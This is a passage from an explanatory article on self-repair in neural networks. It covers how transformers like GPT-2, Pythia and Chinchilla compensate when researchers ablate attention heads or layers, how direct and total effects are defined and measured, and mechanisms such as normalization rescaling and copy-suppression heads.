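# Interpreting interventions on neural networks and other systems that restore their outputs after perturbation

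## What does changing one component of a network show, and why does compensation matter?

Mechanistic interpretability studies how the parts of a trained neural network compute its outputs. In ablation, one of the field's standard experiments, researchers replace the output of one part with something uninformative, rerun the network on the same input, and measure how much the answer changes. A large change suggests that the part mattered for that answer, and a small change suggests that it didn't.

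That second inference fails in a network that compensates. In transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, later parts often change their own output after an ablation, often in the direction that restores the answer. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, named this after the monster that regrows its heads. When the output barely changes, the ablated part may have been doing nothing relevant, or it may have been doing a great deal and other parts made up for its loss. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, warn that when a network compensates, ablation can understate how much a part matters and mislead about its function.

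A well-studied case comes from GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". Three parts called name-mover heads help write that name into the output. The model's preference for "Mary" over "John" is 2.57 on the scale explained below, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three heads changes it by only 0.28, about 11%. This small change understates the heads' importance, because eight other heads take over their work once the three are gone. Ablating both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

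Other systems also compensate for perturbations. If someone opens a window in winter in a room with a thermostat, the temperature may hardly change because the furnace burns more fuel. The steady temperature doesn't show that the open window lets out no heat. Theorists of causation studied such systems long before transformers existed, but how much of their theory applies to transformers is an open question.

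### The parts of a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps a long vector of numbers for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's initial encoding and the output of every layer so far. Attention heads read from the stream at one position and add the result to the stream at another. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, each made up of many neurons, read from the stream and add to it one position at a time. The heads in a layer run in parallel and add their outputs separately, so a researcher can change one without changing the others. A "component" is anything a researcher can change separately in this way, whether a head, an MLP layer or a single neuron.

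This design also explains how later components can respond to an ablation without a separate signal that it occurred. Their input is a sum, and the ablation changes that input by changing one term.

After the last layer, the model rescales the residual stream by a normalization factor that depends on the stream's overall size, then multiplies the result by a fixed matrix. This produces a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A further step turns the logits into probabilities. As long as the normalization factor stays constant, each logit is the sum of one contribution from each component, so a researcher can calculate how much any component adds to the logit for "Mary".

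Most of the important numbers here are margins, meaning the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a particular wrong one. Ahmad and colleagues apply the same idea but average over several tokens for each answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this measure more than the alternatives because contributions to it add up. Adding 2 to the right answer's logit raises the margin by 2 regardless of the other logits, but it might raise that answer's probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. However, the margin can also rise because the wrong answer's logit falls, so a change that damages the model indiscriminately may look like an improvement.

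### What goes in the component's place

There is no neutral way to remove a component, since later components will read something in its place. Researchers use three main substitutes:

- Zero ablation puts in a vector of zeros. This is simple but arbitrary, because zero has no special meaning inside the network. As Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, point out, a neuron's default output may be some other number, and then zero is a value the rest of the network does not expect.
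- Mean ablation puts in the component's average output over some set of inputs.
- Resample ablation puts in the output that the component produced on one other input.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. If every prompt is an English sentence about two people and a gift, the ablation preserves whatever the component contributes to handling English. A description of the effect of removing a head is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what replaced the head's output and where the replacement came from.

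Activation patching replaces a component's output in one run with its output from another. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal values, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, replaces one component's output with the saved one, and measures the logits for "Rome" and "Paris". Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, the experiment finds components that deal with the landmark, not those that handle grammar. The experimenter can also patch from a run that gives the right answer into one that doesn't, to see whether the patch restores the answer.

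Corrupting a component in a normal run and restoring it in a corrupted run can lead to different conclusions. Suppose either of two components is enough to produce the answer. Corrupting just one doesn't change the answer, because the other still works, but restoring either one in a corrupted run brings the answer back. A researcher who only corrupted components, one at a time, would miss both of these.

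Compensation complicates the usual goal of this work, which is to find a circuit, a set of components that together produce some behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda concede that backup heads do not fit well into attempts to define a circuit. Gong and colleagues explain that standard scores taken from the intact network can undervalue both the original component, because other components make up for its loss, and the backup, because it has not yet started compensating.

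### The forward pass as a causal model

Researchers use structural causal models (SCMs), a formalism from the theory of causation, to define exactly what an ablation measures. An SCM has exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous variables, each with an equation that computes its value from its direct causes. It also has a probability distribution over the exogenous variables. The values of the exogenous variables, together with the equations, determine the values of all the endogenous variables.

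Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes out a small network this way:

H₁ = f₁(X)  H₂ = f₂(H₁)  Y = f₃(H₂)

X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are layers of internal values, and Y = f₃(H₂) is the output. An intervention replaces an equation and leaves the others unchanged. For example, Judea Pearl's do-operator, written do(H₂ = 0), replaces H₂ = f₂(H₁) with H₂ = 0. H₁ keeps its value because it doesn't depend on H₂, and Y becomes f₃(0).

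In a structural causal model of a transformer, the prompt is the exogenous variable, the outputs of the components and the logits are endogenous variables, and each component's computation is an equation. Zero ablation of a component's output A is do(A = 0). Activation patching is do(A = a′), where a′ is the value A took on another prompt. Within one forward pass, meaning one run from prompt to logits, layers can affect only later layers, so the causal graph has no loops. The model also has no noise, so the prompt and the intervention completely determine the output.

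Interpretability research is nearly the reverse of most causal research, as McGrath and colleagues observe. An epidemiologist has a few variables with clear meanings but doesn't know the equations that relate them. An interpretability researcher knows every equation and parameter, can intervene on any variable and read them all at once, but mostly doesn't know what they mean. More data would therefore not settle whether a compensated component was important, because two researchers could agree on the result of every possible run and still disagree.

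### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let Y be the margin on some prompt, a the value component A has in the intact run, and a′ its replacement. Let M stand for everything else between A and the output, including the normalization factor. M has the value m in the intact run and settles at m′ when A is ablated and the rest of the network is free to respond. Three differences matter:

Total effect: TE = Y(do(A = a′)) − Y

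Direct effect: DE = Y(do(A = a′, M = m)) − Y

Indirect effect: IE = Y(do(A = a, M = m′)) − Y

To measure the total effect, a researcher ablates A and lets the consequences spread. For the direct effect, the researcher ablates A but holds everything else at its original values. For the indirect effect, the researcher leaves A alone and gives everything else the values it would have had after the ablation. These definitions follow *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), which illustrates them with a birth-control pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill may raise the risk directly, but it also prevents pregnancy, which itself raises the risk. A trial that measured only the total effect might therefore find little, even if the direct effect were substantial.

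These quantities are hard to measure in people. Measuring the direct effect requires giving someone the treatment while holding the intermediate factors at the level they would have had without it, which means observing the same person both treated and untreated. With a network, the researcher can observe both conditions by rerunning the prompt. Ordinary ablation gives the total effect. McGrath and colleagues show that the direct effect can be calculated by passing the component's old and new outputs directly through the final matrix, with the normalization factor held at its original value, and taking the difference.

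Mueller and colleagues, like many interpretability researchers, use "indirect effect" for what is defined above as the total effect, the change in the output when a component changes and everything downstream responds. They call it indirect because they treat the *prompt* as the cause and the component as a mediator between the prompt and the output. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) also starts from the prompt. Here, the component is the cause and later components are the mediators.

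Self-repair is the gap between the total effect and the direct effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, write it as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the right answer's logit after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in what the ablated component itself contributes to that logit. (For them "direct effect" means the contribution, so their ΔDE is what the definitions above call the direct effect.) In their example, a head adds 0.5 to the right answer. Ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The same subtraction works for margins.

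The meaning of negative self-repair depends on whether the component was helping. If it was, later components have made things worse, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage. If it was pushing against the right answer, compensation lowers the logit, so negative self-repair is expected. Compensation can also overshoot, leaving the model with a better score than before.

### A toy circuit

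Take a network whose margin on some prompt is 3.0. Attention head A contributes 2.0 of that directly, and everything else contributes 1.0. A researcher ablates A with a replacement that adds nothing to the margin, and the margin falls to 2.4. Four runs describe the situation:

| Run | From A | From everything else | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| A removed, the rest held fixed | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
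| A removed, the rest free to respond | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| A kept, the rest set to its values after the removal | 2.0 | 2.4 | 4.4 |

The total effect is 2.4 − 3.0 = −0.6, and the direct effect is 1.0 − 3.0 = −2.0. Self-repair is −0.6 − (−2.0) = +1.4, so the rest of the network offset 70% of the direct effect of removing A. Percentages like this are convenient when the direct effect is large, but they become very large when it is close to zero. Rushing and Nanda found that such fractions often took extreme, meaningless values.

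The indirect effect is 4.4 − 3.0 = +1.4, the same as self-repair. Pearl proves that the total effect always equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, here from an ablated A to an intact one. Self-repair is therefore always the margin that would be lost if A stayed ablated and everything else returned to its old values, which is here 2.4 − 1.0 = 1.4. It equals the indirect effect in the toy circuit because contributions there simply add, so reversing the change only flips the sign of the indirect effect, and the total effect equals the direct effect plus the indirect effect. In a real transformer, the normalization factor rescales the whole sum, so self-repair and the indirect effect are only approximately equal.

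A second head, B, contributes 0.6 to the margin, and no other component responds when it is removed. Its total effect is −0.6, the same as A's. Ranking components by ablation therefore places A and B together, though A contributes more than three times as much to the intact network's answer. Ranking by direct effect separates them but doesn't show what happens when either is removed. The extra 1.4 after A's removal may come from components that were idle until then or from components that had been counteracting A, and even the full set of numbers for A doesn't show which.

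We can say that A adds 2.0 to the margin on this prompt, and that replacing its output in this particular way lowers the margin by 0.6. Researchers usually want to claim more than this: that A is important, that the network relies on A, that A is why the model answered "Mary", or that A belongs in the circuit. Rushing and Nanda ask whether a head that the rest of the network compensates for completely is "irrelevant or important yet compensated for", and leave the question open. Which of these claims do the numbers −0.6, −2.0 and +1.4 support, and what further experiment would each of the others need?

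## How much of a removed component's effect do language models restore?

In the toy circuit, the network restored 70% of what head A had contributed. In real language models, the average share restored ranges from about 2% to more than 100%, depending on the model, the kind of damage and the choice of prompts. Researchers first found the effect by accident in 2022, in a model released three years earlier.

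### Name-movers and backups in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to find every attention head that GPT-2 small uses for one task, indirect object identification (IOI). Each prompt names two people and then mentions one of them again, as in the earlier example with Mary and John, and the right continuation is the name that appears only once. They generated prompts from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average margin of 3.56.

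The experiment used mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over prompts from the same template that contained three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name should come next.

To find the heads that write the answer, Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output only along its direct route to the logits and held all the other heads at their original outputs. This approximates the direct effect, except that the MLP layers can still respond. Three heads stood out, all in the last third of the network. An attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens it can read from, and these three put an average of 0.59 on the right name. They also copied almost any name they attended to. In a test of copying, the name was among the head's top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called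 these three heads name-movers. They called two other heads negative name-movers because those heads lowered the logit of the name they attended to.

Wang and colleagues then ablated all three name-movers at once to check whether they had overlooked any others. The margin fell by only 5%. When they repeated their search in the ablated network, they found several heads that previously had little direct effect but now pushed the output towards the right name. They selected eight of these using a threshold they describe as arbitrary, and called them backup name-movers.

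Four of the eight backup heads behave much like the original name-movers, two attend equally to both names, and two attend mainly to the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. The negative name-movers also responded to the ablation. They suppressed the right name less, and one of them began to promote it.

The 5% is a share of the whole margin, so to work out what fraction of the name-movers' contribution the network restored, we also need to know how much they contributed. The loss was about 0.18 logits. If the three heads had been supplying 3 logits between them, the network restored 94% of their contribution, and if they had been supplying 1, it restored 82%. The loss also varies between experiments. Gong and colleagues found a loss of 11% for the same three heads.

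Wang and colleagues suspected that the compensation came from dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. They didn't know whether compensation would occur in other tasks.

### Whole layers in a 7-billion-parameter model

McGrath and colleagues answered both questions in 2023. They studied a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The model compensated for removed components even though it was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for compensation. They also used a different task, with 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played (baseball).

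Each of the model's 32 layers has an attention layer (all of its heads together) and an MLP layer. McGrath and colleagues ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time, at the last token of the prompt, replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts. They tracked the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first, minus the average logit over the vocabulary. If an ablation lowers the logits of all sports equally, this measure falls but the margin between baseball and football stays the same.

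They expected the total effect of ablating a layer to be at least as large as the layer's direct effect, because ablation would remove the layer's own contribution and probably also disrupt later layers that relied on it. Instead, the total effect was smaller for most prompts and layers, and the two were only weakly related except in late layers.

In one example, they ablated attention layer 18. Attention layer 20 then contributed more to the answer, the other attention layers hardly changed, and many of the later MLP layers opposed the answer less. To add up such responses over the whole network, they defined a compensatory effect. For an ablated attention layer k, it is

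CE = Σ ΔDE(attention layer l), for l > k, + Σ ΔDE(MLP layer l), for l ≥ k

where ΔDE is a layer's direct contribution to the logit in the ablated run minus its contribution in the intact run. The second sum starts at k because each MLP layer comes after the attention layer with the same number. In the toy circuit, this equals the self-repair of 1.4.

For each layer, they compared the compensatory effect with the direct effect across all 1,209 prompts and fitted a straight line. The slope estimates the share of the lost contribution that later layers replace. The proportion of variance explained measures how closely individual prompts follow the line, and it peaked at 92% at layer 23. This is not the share of the loss that the network restored, because a network that always restored exactly a tenth would have 100% of the variance explained.

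The slope was below one at every layer past layer 13, so compensation there was incomplete on average. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

That figure doesn't apply to the early layers or the last ones. Ablating an early layer does a lot of damage because later layers use its output. But early layers contribute almost nothing to the logits directly, so there is hardly any direct contribution to restore. The last layers do contribute directly, but few layers come after them that could respond.

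### Single heads on ordinary text

Because removing a whole layer is a drastic change and short factual prompts are unusual text, Rushing and Nanda ablated one attention head at a time on ordinary text. Their main test used Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter model from 2023, and a million tokens from The Pile, the model's training data. They replaced each head's output with its output on an unrelated passage and measured the logit of the token that actually came next.

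For many heads, this logit fell by less than the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda found the same pattern in other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama-7B, mostly among heads in later layers. It appeared even in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where no attention or MLP layer follows and only the final normalization can change.

Each head contributes much on only a small fraction of tokens. To avoid averaging over noise, Rushing and Nanda calculated each head's average self-repair on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. These tokens aren't typical. Rushing and Nanda point out that when one head strongly predicts the next token, other components probably do too. Compensation may therefore be easier on these tokens.

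Even there, self-repair was usually partial, and ablation still caused a small loss. The amount of self-repair also varied so much between heads that Rushing and Nanda reject any general rule, such as the network restoring 70% of every late head's direct effect.

They found that ablating single heads gave results just as noisy as ablating layers, though they had hoped for cleaner ones. They picked four heads in Pythia-410M and plotted the direct effect and the loss for 5,000 individual tokens. Two of the heads showed self-repair on average, but individual tokens varied widely around that average. For the other two, the size of the direct effect was a poor predictor of the size of the loss. One of these had substantial direct effects, which suggests that the network may have restored nearly all of them.

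On some tokens the compensation was larger than the original contribution, so the model did better without the head. An average over tokens can hide this. If a network restores none of a head's effect on half of the tokens and 140% of it on the other half, the average is 70%, even though no token has that value.

Models may not compensate at all for the loss of some heads. Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally, without figures, that previous-token heads and induction heads don't seem to be repaired. A previous-token head copies information about each token to the next position. Induction heads use this information to continue repeated sequences. If "Potter" followed "Harry" earlier in the text, they raise the logit of "Potter" when "Harry" appears again. Rushing and Nanda speculate that these tasks are so basic that the model has heads dedicated to them, but they didn't test this.

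### Larger and more recent models

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed recent measurements. It returns to the IOI task to test whether large models compensate as well as small ones. Six Pythia models allow a fairly clean comparison because their developers trained them all on the same text in the same order.

The top ten heads contribute more in some models than in others, so removing ten heads from each would not have been a fair test. Gupta and colleagues instead chose the damage in each model so that the removed heads had been contributing a similar amount, about 0.8 logits, to the margin. They zeroed the heads that did most to support the right name and, where necessary, turned down one more head instead of removing it completely. They then tested the models on 2,000 new prompts. The share restored is self-repair divided by the removed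 contribution:

| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Fall in margin | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

In the three smallest models the margin rose slightly after the damage, and in the two largest about two thirds of the loss reached the output. Most of this change occurs between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, so it isn't gradual. There is only one trained model of each size, and the error bars reflect only variation between prompts. A 2.8B model trained from a different starting point might give results closer to those of the smaller models.

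A second experiment supports the trend. Gupta and colleagues damaged the heads by storing their weights at 4-bit precision, as companies do to make models cheaper to run. In Pythia, the share restored fell from 45% in the 410M model to 9% in the 12B model, though not steadily. In Meta's 2022 OPT models, it fell from 59% at 125 million parameters to 2% at 6.7 billion.

The share restored also depends heavily on the experiment, even for the same model on the same task. Pythia-410M restored 108% when the researchers removed 0.8 logits of contribution, but about 80% when they removed its top ten heads, which contribute more than that. Under 4-bit storage it restored 45%. With a deliberately crude version of 4-bit storage, ten heads lost 1.70 logits of contribution and the margin fell by 0.54, so the model restored 68%.

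This makes it hard to compare studies. McGrath and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model restored about 70% of the lost effect, while Gupta and colleagues found 32% in a model of almost the same size. But McGrath's group removed whole layers, used factual prompts and measured a single logit, while Gupta's group removed selected heads, used IOI prompts and measured a margin. Any of these differences, or differences between the models themselves, could explain the gap.

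Compensation also occurs in larger models. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, Gupta and colleagues removed so many heads that their combined contribution was larger than the original margin. Without compensation, the model would have preferred the wrong name, but on average it still preferred the right one. They also found compensation in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024. In eight models outside the GPT-2 family, Gong and colleagues looked for components that become more important after a removal. In all eight, the components they selected completed a circuit better than random ones did.

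Ahmad and colleagues studied four models from 2024, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, on a task that asks whether a statement is true or false. In each model, one or two neurons had a large influence on the verdict. Setting these neurons to the values they take on the opposite statement reduced the margin by 53 to 57%. Most of the later components they examined shifted in the direction that opposes this loss, so the models lost over half their margin despite compensating. The share restored can't be calculated from this experiment, because it measures the neurons' total effect and not their direct effect.

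None of the shares above comes from a model released in 2025 or 2026. If the trend in Pythia continued, today's much larger models would restore little of a removed component's effect, but six models on one task are weak evidence for that. Developers also now train models in ways that Pythia's developers didn't, and these experiments don't show how those methods affect compensation.

### State-space and image models

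Some networks other than transformers also keep working after researchers remove parts of them. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studied a state-space model with 370 million parameters. A state-space model reads text one token at a time and carries information forward in a hidden state that it updates at each step. It has no attention heads, but its layers add their outputs to a residual stream, as a transformer's do.

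Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used a version of IOI with three names. They removed layers one at a time, always choosing the layer whose removal reduced accuracy the least. They could remove about half of the model's 48 layers with little effect on accuracy, and they got a similar result in GPT-2 small. Two layers were indispensable.

This could be compensation, or the removed layers may have had nothing to do with the task. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because the model will still choose the right name if the margin falls from 3 to 0.5. To find out whether Mamba compensates, a researcher would have to calculate each layer's direct effect and compare it with the fall in the margin. The residual stream makes this possible, as it does in a transformer.

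McGrath and colleagues point to a 2016 experiment in which Andreas Veit and colleagues removed layers from image classifiers with residual connections. Veit and colleagues concluded that the layers often didn't depend on one another. That would explain the classifiers' robustness without other layers compensating for the lost contribution, because layers that don't depend on a removed layer work as before. Neither this experiment nor the Mamba one distinguishes compensation from independence between layers, so the evidence for self-repair here is limited to transformers.

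### Correcting for compensation

The measured share of a removed component's effect that networks restore varies between tokens, heads and models, and even between ways of damaging the same heads. If networks always restored 70%, researchers could infer from a 0.3 drop in the margin that the component's direct contribution was 1.0. Because the share isn't fixed, they have to measure the direct effect of the particular component on the prompts they are studying.

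Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so an important component may still look important after the network has compensated for much of its loss. In that case, removing components is a mostly reliable way to sort them into important and unimportant. It is less reliable for borderline components and for narrow tasks on which the network restores the whole effect, as it nearly does for the three name-movers on the IOI task.

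Measuring direct effects can still miss compensation, because many components work indirectly. In the IOI circuit, one group of heads steers the name-movers away from the repeated name by influencing where they attend, but writes little of the answer itself. If someone removes these heads and other heads take over the steering, the margin hardly changes, so the total effect is close to zero. The direct effect is also close to zero, because the removed heads wrote little of the answer. Measured self-repair is therefore near zero too, even though the network has compensated almost completely.

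Rushing and Nanda describe their focus on direct effects as a strong limitation. This focus also makes their anecdote about previous-token heads harder to interpret, since these heads affect the output largely by supplying information to other heads. McGrath and colleagues face the same limitation with attention layer 20, which contributed more to the logit after they ablated layer 18. Layer 20 might also have supplied later layers with information that they normally get from layer 18. McGrath and colleagues say that distinguishing these possibilities would require ablating several layers together.

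Adding up contributions can also hide compensation in another way. After Gupta and colleagues damaged Pythia-12B, the changes in its remaining attention heads, excluding those that suppress the right name, added up to only 0.07 logits in favour of the right name. But when the researchers held 34 of the responding heads at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.30 logits. Part of the gap between the two figures may come from later layers, which react to these heads' outputs. Gupta and colleagues also suggest, but haven't yet tested, that in larger models some heads' responses help and others hurt, so much of the response cancels out in the sum.

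## What inside the network produces the restoration?

The 1.4 that the toy circuit recovered after losing head A must have come from a change elsewhere in the calculation. Researchers have found several mechanisms for this, which differ more than the term "self-repair" suggests. Part of the recovery can come from a division the network performs just before it calculates the logits, even if no component changes its output.

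### Rescaling the residual stream

A transformer divides the final residual stream by a normalization factor S, which is proportional to the stream's length as a vector. If an ablation shortens the stream, S falls, and every remaining contribution to the logits grows. Rushing and Nanda had expected attention heads and MLP layers to produce nearly all self-repair, and were surprised that normalization produces a noticeable part of it.

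The simplest case is a head in the last layer of a Pythia model, where attention and MLP layers work side by side on the same input and only the final normalization can respond. Let r be the final residual stream and u the vector in the final matrix that belongs to the right token. Then

logit = (r · u) / S

The ablation changes the head's output by Δh. The stream becomes r + Δh and the factor becomes S′, so

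new logit = (r · u) / S′ + (Δh · u) / S′

The change in the head's direct effect, calculated with the original factor, is ΔDE = (Δh · u) / S. Substituting this and subtracting the old logit gives

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

The first term is a bonus on the whole of the old logit. The second is the expected loss, slightly enlarged.

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and the ablation makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The bonus is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the loss is 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in the length of the stream therefore restores 58% of the head's contribution.

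The bonus is much smaller for margins, because the wrong answer's logit also grows by 2%, which cancels most of the gain. The same formula applies, with the margin in place of the logit. If the margin is 3 and the head contributed 0.5 of it, the bonus is 0.06 and the margin falls by 0.45, so rescaling restores only 10%.

Deleting the head's output h from the stream leaves a shorter vector unless the rest of the stream points substantially against h. On tokens where other components support the same answer as the head, the rest of the stream tends to point the same way as h. Resample ablation replaces h with another vector, which adds back some length, though usually in an unrelated direction.

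The measurements fit this account. Rushing and Nanda ablated a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, chosen because it shows the effect well, and measured S/S′ on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The ratio was above 1 on all of these tokens under zero ablation, on 99% under mean ablation and on 91% under resample ablation. Zero-ablating another last-layer head sometimes raised the correct answer's logit, even though that head had been supporting the answer.

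### How much of self-repair is rescaling?

Across several models, Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling restores around 30% of a head's direct effect. They added up the changes in all later heads and MLP layers, subtracted the sum from the total self-repair, and attributed the remainder to normalization. They divided this remainder by the head's direct effect on each token and clipped the result to between 0 and 100%. They treat the figure as a sign that the effect exists, not as a precise measurement.

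In places they also describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a network restores 70% of a head's effect and rescaling restores 30% of that effect, rescaling accounts for 30/70, or about 43%, of the self-repair.

Ahmad and colleagues found a much lower limit on their true-or-false task. They measured the normalization factor in three models while pushing the influential neurons towards, and then past, the values these neurons take on the opposite statement. For one responding neuron in each model, they calculated that rescaling could explain at most 4.5% of the change in the neuron's contribution, and in half of the cases rescaling would have moved the contribution in the wrong direction.

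The 4.5% comes from a neuron in Qwen2.5-7B that lowered the margin by 2.86 in the intact model. Under the strongest intervention, S/S′ was 0.89, which alone would have raised the neuron's contribution by 0.11 × 2.86 = 0.31. The contribution rose by 6.94, and 0.31 is 4.5% of that.

The 30% and the 4.5% can both be right because they are shares of different things. The 30% is the change rescaling makes to the whole logit, as a share of what the removed head contributed. The 4.5% is the change rescaling makes to one neuron's contribution, as a share of that neuron's change. In the worked example, rescaling adds 0.30 to a logit of 15, but it would add only 0.06 to a contribution of 3.

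The interventions also differ in how they change the stream's length. Deleting a component usually shortens the stream. Swapping in the value from the opposite statement adds a vector that points the other way, and an exaggerated swap adds a longer vector than the one it replaced. The stream therefore grew in several of the conditions that Ahmad and colleagues tested, which made the remaining contributions smaller. They accept that rescaling matters when researchers delete components, and they would still hold the rescaling factor fixed in such experiments.

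Gong and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small by holding the normalization factors at their original values. Their method ranks heads by how much more ablating each one matters after the three name-movers are removed. With normalization fixed, the eight known backup heads kept about 80% of this increase, while the average change for the other heads fell below zero. The chance that the method ranks a backup head above another head rose from 94% to 98%. Rescaling therefore doesn't create the backups. If anything, it makes them harder to find by inflating the apparent importance of heads unrelated to the task.

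Rescaling multiplies every logit by the same positive number, so on a single prompt it can shrink or enlarge a margin but can't change its sign. It therefore can't explain why GPT-2 XL, in the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, still gave the right name the higher logit on average after losing more than its entire margin, so other components must have changed their outputs.

### Components that write against earlier ones

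One such change is that a later component stops opposing the ablated one. Rushing and Nanda give the example of an early component that adds x to a logit and a later one that responds by adding −0.7x, for a total of 0.3x. Zeroing the early component removes both contributions, so the logit falls by 0.3x rather than by the early component's direct effect of x. The usual definition counts the 0.7x difference as repair.

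This mechanism restores the output only if the later component responds to the earlier one. If a third component further upstream drives both instead, removing the earlier component leaves the later one's opposing effect unchanged, and the logit falls by the full x.

McGrath and colleagues use two toy equations to distinguish this mechanism, erasure, from backup. In both, the output is y = x + f, where x is an early component that normally equals the input u, and f is the later response. Setting x to zero leaves y unchanged in both cases, but for different reasons. With erasure, f = −x, so y is always 0 and x never influences it. With backup, f is 0 when x has its normal value and u when it doesn't, so y stays at u because f replaces what x contributed.

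In the 7-billion-parameter model, how much of the response came from attention layers and how much from MLP layers depended on which attention layer was ablated. Later attention layers contributed more when the ablated layer was earlier in the network. By layer 22, the MLP layers' response predicted compensation better than the attention layers' response did. At layer 23, where compensation followed direct effects most closely, almost all of the compensation came from MLP layers opposing the answer less.

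Rushing and Nanda looked at individual neurons in these MLP layers. They ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and took the tokens on which that layer compensated most. For each token, they found the neuron whose contribution rose most. On many of these tokens, the neuron had been pushing against the right answer and pushed less after the ablation. Measuring only whole layers would have hidden this, because the layer as a whole usually supported the right answer.

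A few neurons can produce much of the restoration. The last MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet the most responsive one compensated for at least 10% of one late attention head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens where that effect was largest.

Several things complicate the picture of a few dedicated erasure neurons:

- The neurons change from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens.
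- Roughly 40% of the neurons in the layer shift by small amounts, some up and some down. The top few can therefore add up to more than the whole layer's response.
- In Llama-7B, only the single most responsive neuron typically opposed the answer beforehand. The next few didn't.
- Picking the neuron with the largest rise out of thousands favours neurons that started low, so some of the pattern may come from the selection.

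### A head that suppresses copying

The best-understood case of erasure is attention head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name-movers from the IOI circuit. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied this head. Before then, nobody had explained why a model would contain a head that works against the right answer.

The head's behaviour on ordinary text provides an explanation. Language models tend to predict words that have already appeared. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers of GPT-2 small raise the logit of "love". The head attends based on what the residual stream currently predicts, so at "and" it attends to the earlier "love". Its output to the stream then lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

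McDougall and colleagues checked both halves of this mechanism in the head's weights. An attention head matches a query, calculated at the current position, against a key at each earlier position. When they used a predicted token's vector as the query, the best-matching key was that same token's for 96% of the vocabulary. They also calculated that, for 85% of the vocabulary, a token the head attends to is among the ten whose logits the head lowers most.

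This idealized test doesn't fully match the head's behaviour on real prompts, so they also tested the explanation on web text. They deleted everything the head did except copy suppression and measured how far the model's output probabilities moved. Copy suppression alone accounted for 77% of the head's direct effect on those probabilities.

Self-repair follows from this mechanism. In an IOI prompt, the name-movers write "Mary" into the residual stream, and the negative heads attend to "Mary" and suppress it. Without the name-movers, the stream predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads attend to it less and suppress it less. To measure this effect, McDougall and colleagues ablated the three name-movers and compared each later head's contribution to the margin before and after. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total change.

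Backup heads account for much of the remaining 61%. Weakening suppression can't explain their contribution, because they barely opposed the right name beforehand. What triggers the repair is also only partly clear. McDougall and colleagues found that the part of the stream that directly encodes the prediction of "Mary" had little effect on the repair, though it should control the repair if later heads simply responded to how strongly the stream predicts that name.

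In this case self-repair is a side effect of copy suppression, which lowers the model's prediction error on ordinary text. Training would therefore favour the attention head that performs it even if no component ever failed.

### Clearing space in the stream

Elhage and colleagues suggested another reason a network might delete information it has already computed. A transformer has far more neurons than its residual stream has dimensions, so space in the stream is limited. Some components might perform "memory management" by deleting information that later layers no longer need.

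Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear example in a small four-layer model. They tracked how much of one component's output b remains in the stream a at each later point, using the ratio

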